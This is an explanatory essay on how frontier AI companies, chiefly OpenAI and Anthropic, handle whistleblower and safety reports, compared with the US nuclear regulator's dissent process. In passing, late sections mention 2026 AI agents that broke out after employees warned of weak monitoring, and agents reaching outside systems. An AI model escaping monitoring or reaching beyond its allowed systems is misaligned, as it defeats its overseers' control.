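The first person to read a report must understand it well enough to see why it matters, but shouldn't answer to the people it concerns. Few people at an AI company meet both conditions, because those who understand a dangerous test result usually work on the model or work for someone who does.

OpenAI chose independence over expertise, at least in part. AIWI had criticised its 2024 policy for giving the legal team control. The new policy puts Compliance in charge and has it consult subject experts, but AIWI couldn't tell whether these would come from inside or outside the company. If they are insiders and only a dozen people know the field, the expert may be a close colleague of the person who made the reported mistake.

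Compliance can conclude that the right people have already made the decision, or it can take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy gives the reporter no direct route to the committee, so Compliance is another place where a warning can stop, although California's quarterly briefings should eventually bring the report to directors. Sending a concern to the Safety Advisory Group doesn't guarantee action either because, as the Future of Life Institute points out, OpenAI's leadership can override the group.

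Anthropic prioritized expertise in choosing who reads reports. By default, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. He can judge a technical claim without help and has enough standing to act on it. But the officer's job is to oversee compliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy, so a report of a breach often implies that he missed or allowed it.

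Sending each safety report to a compliance officer and an outside director at the same time would make action more likely than relying on the officer to pass it on. Suppose each would act on a given warning with probability 0.7. If the officer has to pass the warning to the director before anything happens, the chance of action is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If both receive it at once and either can act, the chance is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%. These figures assume that the two judge independently, and the gain would be smaller if both relied on the same expert. Sending reports to both also adds a person who could leak the reporter's identity, and few directors would want to read every complaint about expenses, so the rule should apply only to reports about safety.

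Staff may also want to talk to outside experts. OpenAI's policy allows them to go to regulators, law enforcement agencies and legislators without telling the company, but it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Independent evaluators such as METR are not public authorities, so telling them about a danger could count as either permitted or misconduct. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reported that one of them had been a point of contact for an evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Koch co-leads AIWI and is a critic of OpenAI.

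OpenAI replied that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers deny acting outside their jobs. A reporting policy could prevent some disputes like this by naming the outside experts staff may consult and stating what staff may share with them.

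### Reports about an executive

A report about the person who normally receives reports has to go to someone else. At Anthropic, a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer goes to the company's president, according to AIWI, and since February the reporter has been able to choose another leader to receive it. A report about the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is still a problem, because the president, Daniela Amodei, is his sister and the other executives work for him. The policy would be stronger if it named an outside director to receive such reports.

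OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report to an investigator, and it may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious allegations. AIWI found no commitment to a separate procedure for reports about senior leaders. Without one, someone in Compliance would have to notice the conflict and bypass an executive who could affect their career.

Checking a report for names can also miss a conflict of interest. A tester who finds that a model was launched without a required test may not know who approved the launch, so she names nobody. If the approver is also one of the people who read reports, nothing in her report reveals the conflict. The company could look up who made the decision before assigning the case, but it would be simpler to keep everyone who approves launches off the list of first readers, which works even if nobody notices a conflict.

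An outside firm that runs the reporting line can route each report before any employee sees it. The form might list the company's senior leaders and ask the reporter to mark anyone involved. The system would then send the report to a director who isn't marked. The reporter should be able to see who will receive the report before sending it, because a person who has to guess may decide not to send it.

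### Anonymity and two-way messages

In a confidential channel, a few people know the reporter's name and promise to protect it, while in an anonymous channel nobody knows it. Companies can offer both, and many people will accept a confidential channel if they trust the person who reads the reports.

Modern anonymous reporting lines let reporters and investigators exchange messages. The reporter uses a website or telephone service, receives a case number or password, and logs in later to read and answer questions. OpenAI introduced its Integrity Line, which takes spoken and written reports around the clock, in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic uses a system from NAVEX, a company that sells such services. These exchanges matter a great deal for technical reports. An unsigned note that "the biology evaluation was wrong" gives an investigator little to work with, but the answer to one follow-up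 question can identify the run, model, and settings involved.

Anonymous reporting makes it harder for investigators to judge a source's motives and easier for people to make malicious accusations. An anonymous reporter who loses their job may also have a weaker legal claim, because the employer can say it didn't know who wrote the report. A confidential report to a named person leaves a record of who knew the reporter's identity.

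The "Right to Warn" letter asked for a *verifiably* anonymous process. OpenAI states that it cannot access metadata that could identify people who use its reporting line, but employees have to take this on trust. The company could let an independent security firm test the system and publish the result. Employees can also protect themselves by reporting from their own device and internet connection, since an employer can often see which websites people visit on its laptops.

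OpenAI's confidentiality rules depend on where the reporter works. In the EU, OpenAI applies the Directive's consent rule to the reporter's identity and to any information that could reveal it. Elsewhere, it promises only that it will share information with a limited number of people who need to know. A tester in San Francisco has the same reasons to want the stronger rule as a colleague in Dublin, and OpenAI already has to run a process that meets it.

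### When only a few people could know

An anonymous line hides the reporter's name, but the contents of a report can still reveal who wrote it. Suppose four people saw a worrying test result, and one of them, an evaluator, objected to it in a meeting. A week later the company receives an anonymous report about the result. A manager who thinks the evaluator is ten times as likely to have written it as each of the other three would put the chance that she did at 10 in 13, or 77%. Encryption would not change that estimate. By the same estimate, there is a 23% chance that somebody else wrote the report, so the evaluator may be punished for something a colleague did.

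Companies make this problem worse when they ask staff to try ordinary discussion first, as OpenAI does for safety concerns, because by the time the evaluator uses the anonymous line, her colleagues already know she is worried.

The most effective remedy is to let more people see the information. If 40 people could read the test results instead of four, the same manager's estimate would fall from 77% to 20%, and more people might notice a problem. Developers restrict some results for good reason, particularly those that could help someone build a weapon. But they can often tell a wider group that a test took place, how long it ran and whether the model passed, without sharing the dangerous details.

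Investigators can hide that a report exists if the company also regularly checks the records of randomly chosen launches. If nine out of ten checks are routine, a manager who is asked for test logs should think there is only a 10% chance that somebody reported the launch. This works only if routine checks look the same as those prompted by a report, so an investigator who wants one particular log should ask for the whole set.

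Reporters can also protect their identity by choosing what to include. "The log shows six of the ten required test sets" refers to a record that many people might have read, while "as I told the team on Tuesday" identifies the writer. But reporters can remove too much, and OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. Two-way messages help because the reporter can begin with the records and add riskier details only if the investigator needs them.

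If only four people know about a result, asking their team lead about it may be enough to reveal who reported it. Taken literally, the EU appendix to OpenAI's policy would require Compliance to get the reporter's consent before asking. A good practice everywhere would be to send the reporter the planned questions through the anonymous line and let them object or suggest a safer way to get the same answer.

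An outside intermediary could rewrite the report before anyone at the company reads it, removing the writer's style and any unnecessary detail. The intermediary would need enough technical knowledge not to distort the warning, and dangerous information would leave the company. Some systems for reporting sexual assault hold a report until a second person names the same offender, so that nobody has to come forward alone, but waiting for a second report would be too slow when a model is due out next week.

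When only one employee could have known the reported information, none of these measures hides that person's identity. That employee should assume that colleagues will guess who made the report, and may be better off seeing a lawyer and then making a named, confidential report. The company should also assume that colleagues will guess, and rely on preventing retaliation.

### Asking a question before making a report

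Many people who notice something worrying are not sure whether it is a problem. They may want to ask whether a test was mandatory, or what happens after a report, without starting a process they can't stop. Some organisations employ an ombudsman who gives confidential advice and opens a case only if the person wants one.

Staff at AI companies seem to lack a comfortable way to ask about whistleblowing. AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors of frontier developers and found that a large share did not know or understand their company's whistleblowing system. One respondent to its anonymous survey wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn who had attended whistleblowing training. *AI Companies*, the AIWI page that reports these findings, doesn't give the number of interviews, and AIWI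 is campaigning for changes, so the findings don't show how widespread the problem is. A company can easily fix both complaints by training everyone and letting staff ask questions through the anonymous reporting line.

An employee who asks an informal question may not be legally protected, because whistleblower laws protect reports and a court may not treat "would it be a problem if a team skipped a test?" as one. The question also may not start a deadline or leave a record. OpenAI's AI Safety Concerns fall between questions and reports. Staff submit them through the same line as misconduct reports, but the policy sets fixed deadlines only for misconduct. It promises people who raise safety concerns only that they will be told when the review has ended.

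A company that offers informal advice should tell employees at the start that asking a question does not count as making a report. It should also explain how to turn a question into a report, preferably with a single message. The employee should decide whether the concern goes further, unless the adviser hears about an immediate danger, such as agents already reaching outside systems. In that case, the adviser must alert the people who can stop it but leave the employee's name out of the alert.

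### Publishing the policy

Employees can read a public whistleblowing policy without asking anyone at work for it, and can show it to a lawyer. In July 2025 AIWI started the Publish Your Policies campaign, which more than 35 signatories joined, including former employees of AI companies, legal experts and academics. The campaign sorts companies by transparency. Level 0 companies disclose little more than the existence of a policy, Level 1 companies publish the policy itself, and Level 2 companies also publish evidence of how their system performs.

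AIWI argues that a whistleblowing policy contains no trade secrets and that companies in other industries, such as the chip-equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken, already publish theirs. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. A company's lawyers might still object to publishing the policy because a former employee could quote its promises in court, but that possibility is a large part of its value to employees.

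AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. Anthropic published it two weeks before SB 53 took effect, so regulation may have played some part, although the law does not require companies to make such policies public.

The other companies have published much less. Meta and Google DeepMind have described parts of their systems in the Future of Life Institute's survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. In December 2025 the institute's president, Max Tegmark, cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an improvement (Fortune, 2025), but the institute's 2026 edition still does not include Google DeepMind among the companies that have published one. AIWI found at most fragments from xAI and Mistral. The institute's reviewers recommended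 that the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek establish and publicise a whistleblower policy.

A company may have a reporting channel even if it hasn't published a policy. Mistral, for example, has its headquarters in Paris and well over 50 employees, so the law requires it to have a channel.

The institute's index includes a grade for governance and accountability.

| Company | Governance and accountability grade | Answered the 2026 survey |
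|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | No |
| Z.ai | F | Yes |
| xAI | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No |
| Mistral | F | No |

Three of the four indicators behind this grade concern whistleblowing: how open the company is about its policy, how good the policy is, and whether staff seem able to report safely. The fourth is whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Seven experts divided the domains among themselves by expertise, read the evidence, weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and gave each company a letter grade against absolute standards. The institute then averaged the grades.

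The grades are therefore a rough guide to a company's governance and can't show which company has the better reporting line. Anthropic's B may come in large part from its legal structure, since its published whistleblowing policy is narrower than OpenAI's. The institute relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies tell it, so a secretive company with a good system would score badly. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and the October dismissals. Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That may be fair for some indicators, but how a company releases its models has little to do with whether its staff can report a danger.

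The reviewers' comments are more useful than the grades. They credited the better policies for offering several accessible channels, allowing anonymous reports and covering breaches of safety frameworks. But even the leading companies scored at or near zero on some measures of how they handle reports, including investigation standards and quality control. The reviewers also judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had track records that did not match their policies.

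AIWI assessed OpenAI's policy in more detail and found that the 2026 version at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical: a central role for Compliance, a separate category for AI safety, and deadlines for communicating with reporters. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun revising the policy before receiving the recommendations, so AIWI's influence on the changes is uncertain. AIWI's view is also not fully independent of the institute's, because AIWI supported the index's research on whistleblowing policies and used the index's data in its own evaluation.

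AIWI calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's but sees several gaps. The policy does not make the promise against retaliation legally binding. It gives no assurance that OpenAI won't use attorney-client privilege, the right to keep communications with its lawyers secret, to withhold discussions of a report in a later retaliation case. It also does not describe how the company monitors the system or explicitly commit to the monthly updates and quarterly briefings that California requires. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of these things without mentioning them in the policy.

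The policy also has no appeals process. OpenAI warns that it may not resolve every safety concern to the employee's complete satisfaction, which is reasonable when people disagree in good faith. But if Compliance misunderstands a technical report and closes it, the policy doesn't provide for anyone else at the company to review it, and the employee's clearest remaining option is to go to a regulator.

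## Handling a report, from receipt to the board

A report can still be mishandled after it reaches the right person. The company has to acknowledge it, check for conflicts of interest, judge its urgency, preserve the evidence, get a technical opinion from people not involved in the decision, and decide whether to delay anything in the meantime. It then has to escalate the report, reply to the person who made it, keep a record, and allow an appeal. When a launch is close, the first six steps have to fit into about three days.

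### Before anyone investigates

OpenAI (2026) aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. An automatic e-mail would meet that deadline even if nobody had read the report. Reporters who suspect that nobody has read theirs send it again or try a second channel, so duplicate reports are a sign that acknowledgements aren't working. A useful acknowledgement comes from a person, states how urgent the company thinks the matter is, and gives the date of the next message. A reporter who knows that a launch is closer than the company realises can then challenge that assessment immediately.

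A single check for conflicts of interest at the start of a case can miss conflicts among people who join later. OpenAI makes such a check before it assigns a misconduct report, but its investigators later report their findings to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". If that manager approved the launch in question, the conflict arises after the check. The company can find such cases by comparing the names in closed files with the names of the people who made the decisions under investigation.

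Triage usually sorts reports by how serious they are, but for AI it also matters when the harm becomes hard to undo. People may misuse a model that runs on the company's own servers, but the company can still withdraw it. Once the company has published a model's weights, it can't recall them. A moderate problem in a model due for release on Friday may therefore need attention before a grave one in a project that won't finish for a year. The reporter often knows the date, so the reporting form should include a field for it. A company can check its triage by counting the reports it closed only after the event the reporter warned about.

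Evidence about a model can disappear when teams routinely delete old versions to free storage, overwrite earlier test results and set chat messages to expire. Someone outside the launch team needs the authority to copy all of this before the first interview, because the team will learn from the interview that someone has complained. If the case file contains summaries written after the report arrived but no original logs, the company acted too late. It shouldn't leave the copying to the reporter. OpenAI's policy, for example, lists taking documents outside its systems as theft unless the law protects it.

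### Getting a judgement and holding a release

The technical opinion should come from someone who knows the field and had no part in the decision. Such people are scarce, so a company should arrange for them in advance, for example evaluators on other teams or an outside group that has already signed a confidentiality agreement. It also helps to separate factual checks from technical judgments. Anyone who can read a log can find out whether a test ran on the version that will ship, but only a specialist can judge whether a difference between the two versions matters. This step typically fails when a busy handler forwards the report to the team it concerns and passes on the reply. The reporter may recognise the team's arguments in the answer, or notice that nobody asked her any questions.

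While a reported danger is being investigated, someone must be able to delay the release, and it shouldn't be the person responsible for launching on time. Suppose, as rough guesses, that a five-day delay costs $50 million and the danger, if real, would do $5 billion of damage. A delay that would prevent the damage is then worth it if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 1%. But the company bears the whole cost of the delay and only part of the damage, so a launch manager thinking only of the company will require too high a probability before delaying.

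A company could also hold a release by default when it receives an urgent report. OpenAI has a similar rule for severe security alerts, under which staff pause the activity unless they can quickly establish that the alert is false. For a launch, the deadline could be longer, and the release would wait unless a named person cleared the report in writing by then. A disgruntled employee could use this rule to stall a launch, but the company can limit that risk by holding releases only for reports that name a checkable fact, and by letting each hold lapse after three days unless someone renews it with reasons. A company that has handled dozens of urgent reports and never delayed anything should ask whether the person with the power to delay a release feels free to use it.

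### Telling the board and answering the reporter

California requires companies to brief directors at least quarterly. Anthropic's policy provides for quarterly updates to its board and prompt notice of substantiated reports that involve a material safety risk. At OpenAI, staff decide when a report should go to a board committee.

Both approaches could leave directors uninformed in an urgent case. The investigation needed to substantiate a report may not finish before release, and staff who can choose whether to escalate may prefer not to bother the board. A better trigger would be a credible report, confirmed or not, about something the company cannot easily undo. The clearest sign that escalation has failed is a director learning of a concern from a journalist, and a less obvious one is a quarterly summary that lists only closed cases.

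OpenAI promises to send anyone who reports misconduct an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances, and to share as much about the outcome as privacy and the law allow. Many companies send only a sentence confirming that they have reviewed the matter, so the reporter can't tell whether they understood her. A good answer restates the claim, lists what the company checked and found, and explains what will change, but leaves out any discipline of colleagues. If reporters tend to contact regulators or lawyers soon after the closing message, the company probably isn't addressing their concerns in those messages.

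The record should include the original report, the time of each step, the people who handled it and the reasons for the decision. Companies often keep only the outcome, so when a second person reports the same problem a year later, nobody can work out why the first case was closed.

An appeal should go to someone who had no part in the first decision, since an appeal to the original reviewer is little better than none. The company can reasonably limit appeals to new facts or a claim that the first reviewer misunderstood the report. OpenAI's policy has no appeal. AIWI suggests a direct route to the board's Safety and Security Committee as one way to fill that gap. If a series of appeals changes no outcomes, the board should look at who decides them.

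### How the nuclear regulator handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, has one of the most detailed procedures for technical disagreement. Under a management directive (NRC, 2023), an employee or contractor who disputes an established position can file a "differing professional opinion". A separate "non-concurrence" process covers drafts still under review.

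The employee normally talks to managers first. She then files a form that identifies the position she disputes, describes what could happen if the agency keeps it, and rates the issue high, medium or low for urgency, safety significance and complexity. She can also nominate people to review the issue. A programme manager screens the form within ten business days and may spend ten more trying to settle the matter in a meeting between the employee and the decision-maker.

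If that fails, the agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, one of them from her list. Neither her manager nor her manager's manager can chair it, and as far as possible it excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position. The panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks her to agree to it, which makes the panel less likely to review a question she didn't raise. It should not consider her qualifications or motives.

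The panel had 75 business days to report, and the decision-maker then had 30 to reply in writing with reasons. The three earlier steps (screening, informal resolution and appointing the panel) had ten days each, which brought the target to 135 business days, or about six months. An employee who disagreed with the result could appeal to the agency's top manager, or in some cases to the commissioners, who had a further 77 business days. Contractors could not appeal. If an issue seemed to pose an immediate danger to the public, the programme manager had to alert the managers who could act on it and inform the agency's leaders without waiting for the panel.

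The procedure's weak point is that the decision-maker normally heads the office that produced the disputed document and isn't bound by the panel's advice. Only an appeal moves the decision outside that office. The procedure also excludes anonymous opinions, but an employee who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to file on her behalf and relay the panel's questions. That option would be useful at a company where few people know the subject.

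Few people use the process. According to NRC (2014), staff had filed 28 opinions since 2004, and the agency had decided 24. The agency surveyed the 12 submitters who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine felt that management had heard their views, seven thought the process had added value to the final decision, and six had received an award. The survey didn't include anyone who had left, so it probably missed some of the people with the worst experiences.

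People who used the non-concurrence process had a much worse opinion of it. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey in which only 32% of them thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding, and three-quarters reported poor performance reviews after objecting. A study released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) found that about 62% of all staff would use one of the two processes. About 15% would not, and 82% of those feared negative consequences. So a careful written procedure did not by itself convince people that using it was safe.

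A panel can also agree with an employee without much changing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes an objection to the NRC's decision to close a safety finding at the Columbia nuclear plant. The panel upheld 20 of the employee's 24 reasons and recommended that the agency reopen the finding or explain why it had closed it. At the Cooper plant, a panel confirmed errors in April 2018, but in August the Union of Concerned Scientists could find no sign that the regional office had corrected them. In a third case, about letting a reactor run with a backup generator out of service, most of the panel sided with management. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *NRC’s Decision Making* that management had chosen most of the panel's members. The organisation often criticises the NRC and picked these cases, so they don't show how often objections succeed. Outsiders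 can examine such disputes only because the agency publishes many of its records, which AI companies don't do.

The procedure was also slow. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, collected more than 400 complaints about the two processes for the NRC. People who had filed objections mostly doubted that the processes worked, while the managers who decided them mostly worried about the time and staff they took. The agency's data confirmed the delays. Harrison also noted that an official with a "compelling reason" could sign a disputed document before the objection had been fully evaluated, and recommended that the official first consult the head of the enforcement office. An AI company would be tempted to do the same before every launch, and would usually see the deadline as a compelling reason.

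In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for handling differing professional opinions from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. It also aims to finish non-concurrences, which had been taking 59 business days, in 11 to 15. *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the agency now ranks each objection by its importance for safety and checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue. Reviewers work on nothing else until they finish. Two trials averaged 7.5 business days.

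AI companies could easily copy the rule about reviewers' time. The rest of the reform needs more evidence, since both trials were non-concurrences and the pressure for speed came from a law and an executive order meant to get reactors licensed faster. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) had also recommended faster decisions and responses scaled to safety significance. It drew on a workshop and interviews with former NRC staff, held by a group that wants more nuclear power. The posts those staff had held included five as commissioner and four as executive director but only one as engineer, and the people who file objections may see the trade-off differently.

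### Is OpenAI right to avoid a formal investigation?

OpenAI has good reasons for reviewing AI safety concerns without a formal investigation. An investigation aims to find a breach and whoever committed it. Many safety concerns involve no breach, only two competent people who disagree about how alarming a result is. An investigator from the legal or HR department can't settle that disagreement, and colleagues who fear blame will say less and write less down. A review can also be quicker, because it only has to establish who decided and what they knew. The NRC makes a similar distinction. Its process for technical opinions excludes allegations of misconduct, which go to other offices such as its inspector general.

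But the NRC's technical process has safeguards that OpenAI's lacks: a target date, reviewers who as far as possible had no part in the decision, and a written answer with reasons. The label may also worry witnesses. OpenAI forbids retaliation against people for "participating in an investigation", and a colleague who answers questions in a review that officially isn't one may wonder whether this covers her. (It probably does, because the policy also protects anyone who helps another person raise a concern.)

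OpenAI's reviewers ask whether the right people are deciding with enough information. This question has a gap too, because a reviewer could truthfully answer yes even if senior executives released a model without a test they knew the safety framework required.

OpenAI could add the NRC's safeguards while keeping the review informal, and it could close the gap by treating every apparent breach of the framework as possible misconduct. Neither change would require a formal investigation of every concern.

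### Nine days before a release

Suppose a company's safety framework requires it to test whether the final version of each model can help someone make a biological weapon. On a Monday, an engineer notices that the test ran on a version that is now three weeks old, and that the team has trained the model further since. The release is nine days away, and she doesn't know whether anyone has repeated the test. At six that evening she sends a report through the integrity line, giving both version numbers and the release date.

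**Monday (day 0).** The compliance officer on duty sees the date and marks the report urgent. She looks up who approved the test and who is responsible for the launch, and keeps them off the case. Within two hours she asks the engineer, through the line, whether a second test result might exist elsewhere.

**Tuesday (day 1).** The engineer has looked and found none. A security specialist from outside the launch team copies the test log, the list of model versions and the launch checklist. He also copies the same records for four other recent launches, so the request looks like a routine check.

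**Wednesday (day 2).** Two evaluators who did not work on the model confirm within an hour that the versions differ. The later training made the model better at following long procedures, so they can't tell whether the difference matters without repeating the test.

**Thursday (day 3).** The chief risk officer, who can delay a launch and doesn't report to the person running it, orders the company not to release the model until the test has run on the final version. The order doesn't delay the launch yet, since the test takes four days and can still finish in time. He sends a half-page note to the chair of the board's safety committee, and the compliance officer tells the engineer about the decision.

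**Friday to Monday (days 4 to 7).** The test runs.

**Tuesday (day 8).** The old version gave usable help in 1 of 50 attempts, and the final version in 4 of 50, or 8%. The framework's limit is 10%, so the launch manager wants to go ahead. The evaluators object that 50 attempts are too few, because a model that really gave usable help 12% of the time would still score 4 or fewer in about 27% of such tests. The committee chair and the risk officer postpone the release to the following Monday so the team can run 150 more attempts.

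Nine of those attempts produce usable help, bringing the total to 13 out of 200, or 6.5%. A model with a true rate of 12% would produce 13 or fewer less than 1% of the time. The company releases the model five days late. It records the report as substantiated, because the test had run on the wrong version, and tells the engineer that the launch checklist will now compare version numbers automatically.

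The timetable was tight because the test had to start by Friday to leave a day for reading the results. If the compliance officer had opened the report on Wednesday, within the two business days OpenAI allows, and taken until Monday to find an expert, the company would have had to choose between delaying the release and releasing without the test.

The table compares other timetables, counting calendar days from the Monday of the report and ignoring public holidays. The release is on day 9.

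| Timetable | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent track in the example | Release waits for the test | Day 3 |
| OpenAI, misconduct | Reporter receives an update | By day 30 |
| OpenAI, AI safety concern | Reporter learns that the review is over | No stated deadline |
| NRC target since March 2026 | Decision | Days 15 to 29 |
| NRC target before March 2026 | Decision | About day 189 |

OpenAI's 30 days is a maximum, and its policy lets the company act within hours, but employees can't rely on speed the policy doesn't promise. An engineer who may wait 30 days for an update, when the model ships in nine days, has a reason to go straight to a regulator or a journalist. A published urgent track, with a named person who can delay a release, would give her a reason to try the company first.

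### Warnings that reached the top

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, warned the company in December 2023 that its image generator, Copilot Designer, was producing violent and sexual pictures, according to Windows Central. The tool, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model, produced some of these pictures in response to harmless requests. Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* reports that Jones repeatedly urged Microsoft over three months to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and also wrote to US senators.

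In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer wrote to the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, about Copilot's image generator. He also asked Microsoft's board to investigate the decision to keep marketing the tool, according to *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* (Tom's Hardware). Microsoft said it had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels" (Fortune, 2024). Within days, CNBC reported that the company had begun blocking some of the prompts.

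The facts were fairly easy to check, since journalists at CNBC and Tom's Hardware quickly produced similar images. Jones seems not to have received a decision from anyone above the product team. Microsoft's reply implies that he had raised the matter outside the official channel. If so, the managers he told could have passed it on, as OpenAI now requires its managers to do. If Microsoft had considered his warning and accepted the risk, a written answer and a right of appeal might have brought the question to the board before he wrote to a regulator.

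In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent the company's independent directors a 52-page memo warning them about Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, that most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of her claims with the other people involved. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, and made Murati interim chief executive (Fortune, 2023). Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

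The warning had reached the board, which had the most power in the company, and Altman could not block it. But the board handled the later steps badly. According to OpenAI's summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, the board dismissed Altman without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond. The review also found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal, so this was mainly a dispute about trust. The directors may have feared that Altman would rally support if they warned him. But an outside investigator could have preserved the messages and interviewed the executives in confidence before the board voted. The directors would then have had findings to show the staff instead of a one-line reason.

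Unlike Jones, the two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about weak monitoring in 2026 received a direct answer about the substance of their concern. But the answer came from people who also wanted the tests to finish on time. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone without a stake in the schedule assessed the warning before the agents broke out.

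## Preventing and detecting retaliation

The two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about weak monitoring at least got an answer. Colleagues will decide whether to do the same partly based on how they expect to be treated.

### What counts as retaliation

Dismissal is the easiest form of retaliation to see. A manager can also take a researcher off a project, cut the computing time her experiments need, lower her annual review rating or award her fewer shares. These also happen for ordinary reasons, since projects end and computing time is scarce.

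OpenAI's policy defines retaliation as any adverse action taken against someone because they used their rights under the policy, or taken to discourage people from raising concerns in good faith. Examples include demotion and a pattern of deliberately isolating someone. The policy also protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct, and anyone who retaliates may lose their job.

OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Without some exclusion, one report would shield a poor performer indefinitely. But a manager who wants to punish someone would naturally do it through a performance review. Under OpenAI's wording, staff at the US nuclear regulator who said they got poor reviews after raising objections would each have had to argue that the review was dishonest. A narrower exclusion would cover only criticism consistent with what the manager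 had written before the employee's report.

Anthropic's published promise not to retaliate covers reports about its Responsible Scaling Policy, so someone whose manager punished them for raising a different danger would have to rely on the company's other policies.

### Promises a court may not enforce

Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason, unless the real reason is illegal. Whistleblower statutes create exceptions to this rule, but a company's own policy may not. Employment contracts at US technology companies usually include an at-will disclaimer, and AIWI warns that these typically preserve management's full discretion, whatever a policy promises. Some courts treat promises in a staff handbook as part of the contract, but an employee who signed a disclaimer will find that hard to argue.

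The policy therefore matters most to people whom no statute protects, but they may be unable to enforce it. In the earlier example, California law did not protect the marketer for saying that a model worried him, because no rule required the missing test. OpenAI's policy would cover his good-faith safety concern, but if the company dismissed him anyway, he might have no grounds to sue.

A company can fix this by promising, in one clause of the employment contract, not to dismiss anyone or withhold their shares because of a good-faith report, and by making that promise binding despite the at-will terms. Some weak performers would probably file reports to protect their jobs, but the company could still dismiss them for documented poor work. It would have to be ready to prove its reasons, as SB 53 already requires for the reports that law protects.

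### Pay, shares and silence

Every AI developer needs a confidentiality agreement that forbids staff to reveal company secrets. Non-disparagement clauses forbid staff to criticise the company, even without revealing secrets. Both become more powerful when much of a person's pay is in shares.

Technology companies usually grant shares that employees earn, or "vest", over several years. Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $1.2 million that vest monthly over four years. If the company dismisses her after 18 months, she keeps $450,000 and loses $750,000. The prospect of that loss can affect what she reports even if nobody threatens her. Employees normally lose unvested shares when they leave but keep vested shares, which they have already earned. A California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called a threat to take back vested shares "egregious and unusual".

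In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox described the exit agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. The agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Staff also had little time to decide whether to sign, according to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), which summarises Vox's reporting.

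Sam Altman apologised the next day. In a statement quoted by Vox, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He called the provision a mistake and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". A few days later Vox published leaked documents, including incorporation papers that Altman had signed in April 2023. Gizmodo reported that other senior executives had also signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk. Altman's signature means that either nobody at the top of the company caught the clause or someone did and left it in. It does not prove that he knew, because a chief executive can sign papers without reading every clause.

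OpenAI then told former employees that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the obligation was mutual. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post with a partial list of former staff, estimated that over 500 people might have signed and counted five who had publicly reported their release. Some people on the list had moved to jobs in safety evaluation or AI policy, where their opinion of OpenAI mattered. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could easily have taken their silence to mean that they had no criticisms.

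Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. By its own account, it included non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements until mid-2024 and barred some former staff from revealing that they had signed them. It never tied those terms to vested equity, and it has since told people who signed them that they can say so.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a complaint they had filed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report securities violations to the agency, including through confidentiality agreements.

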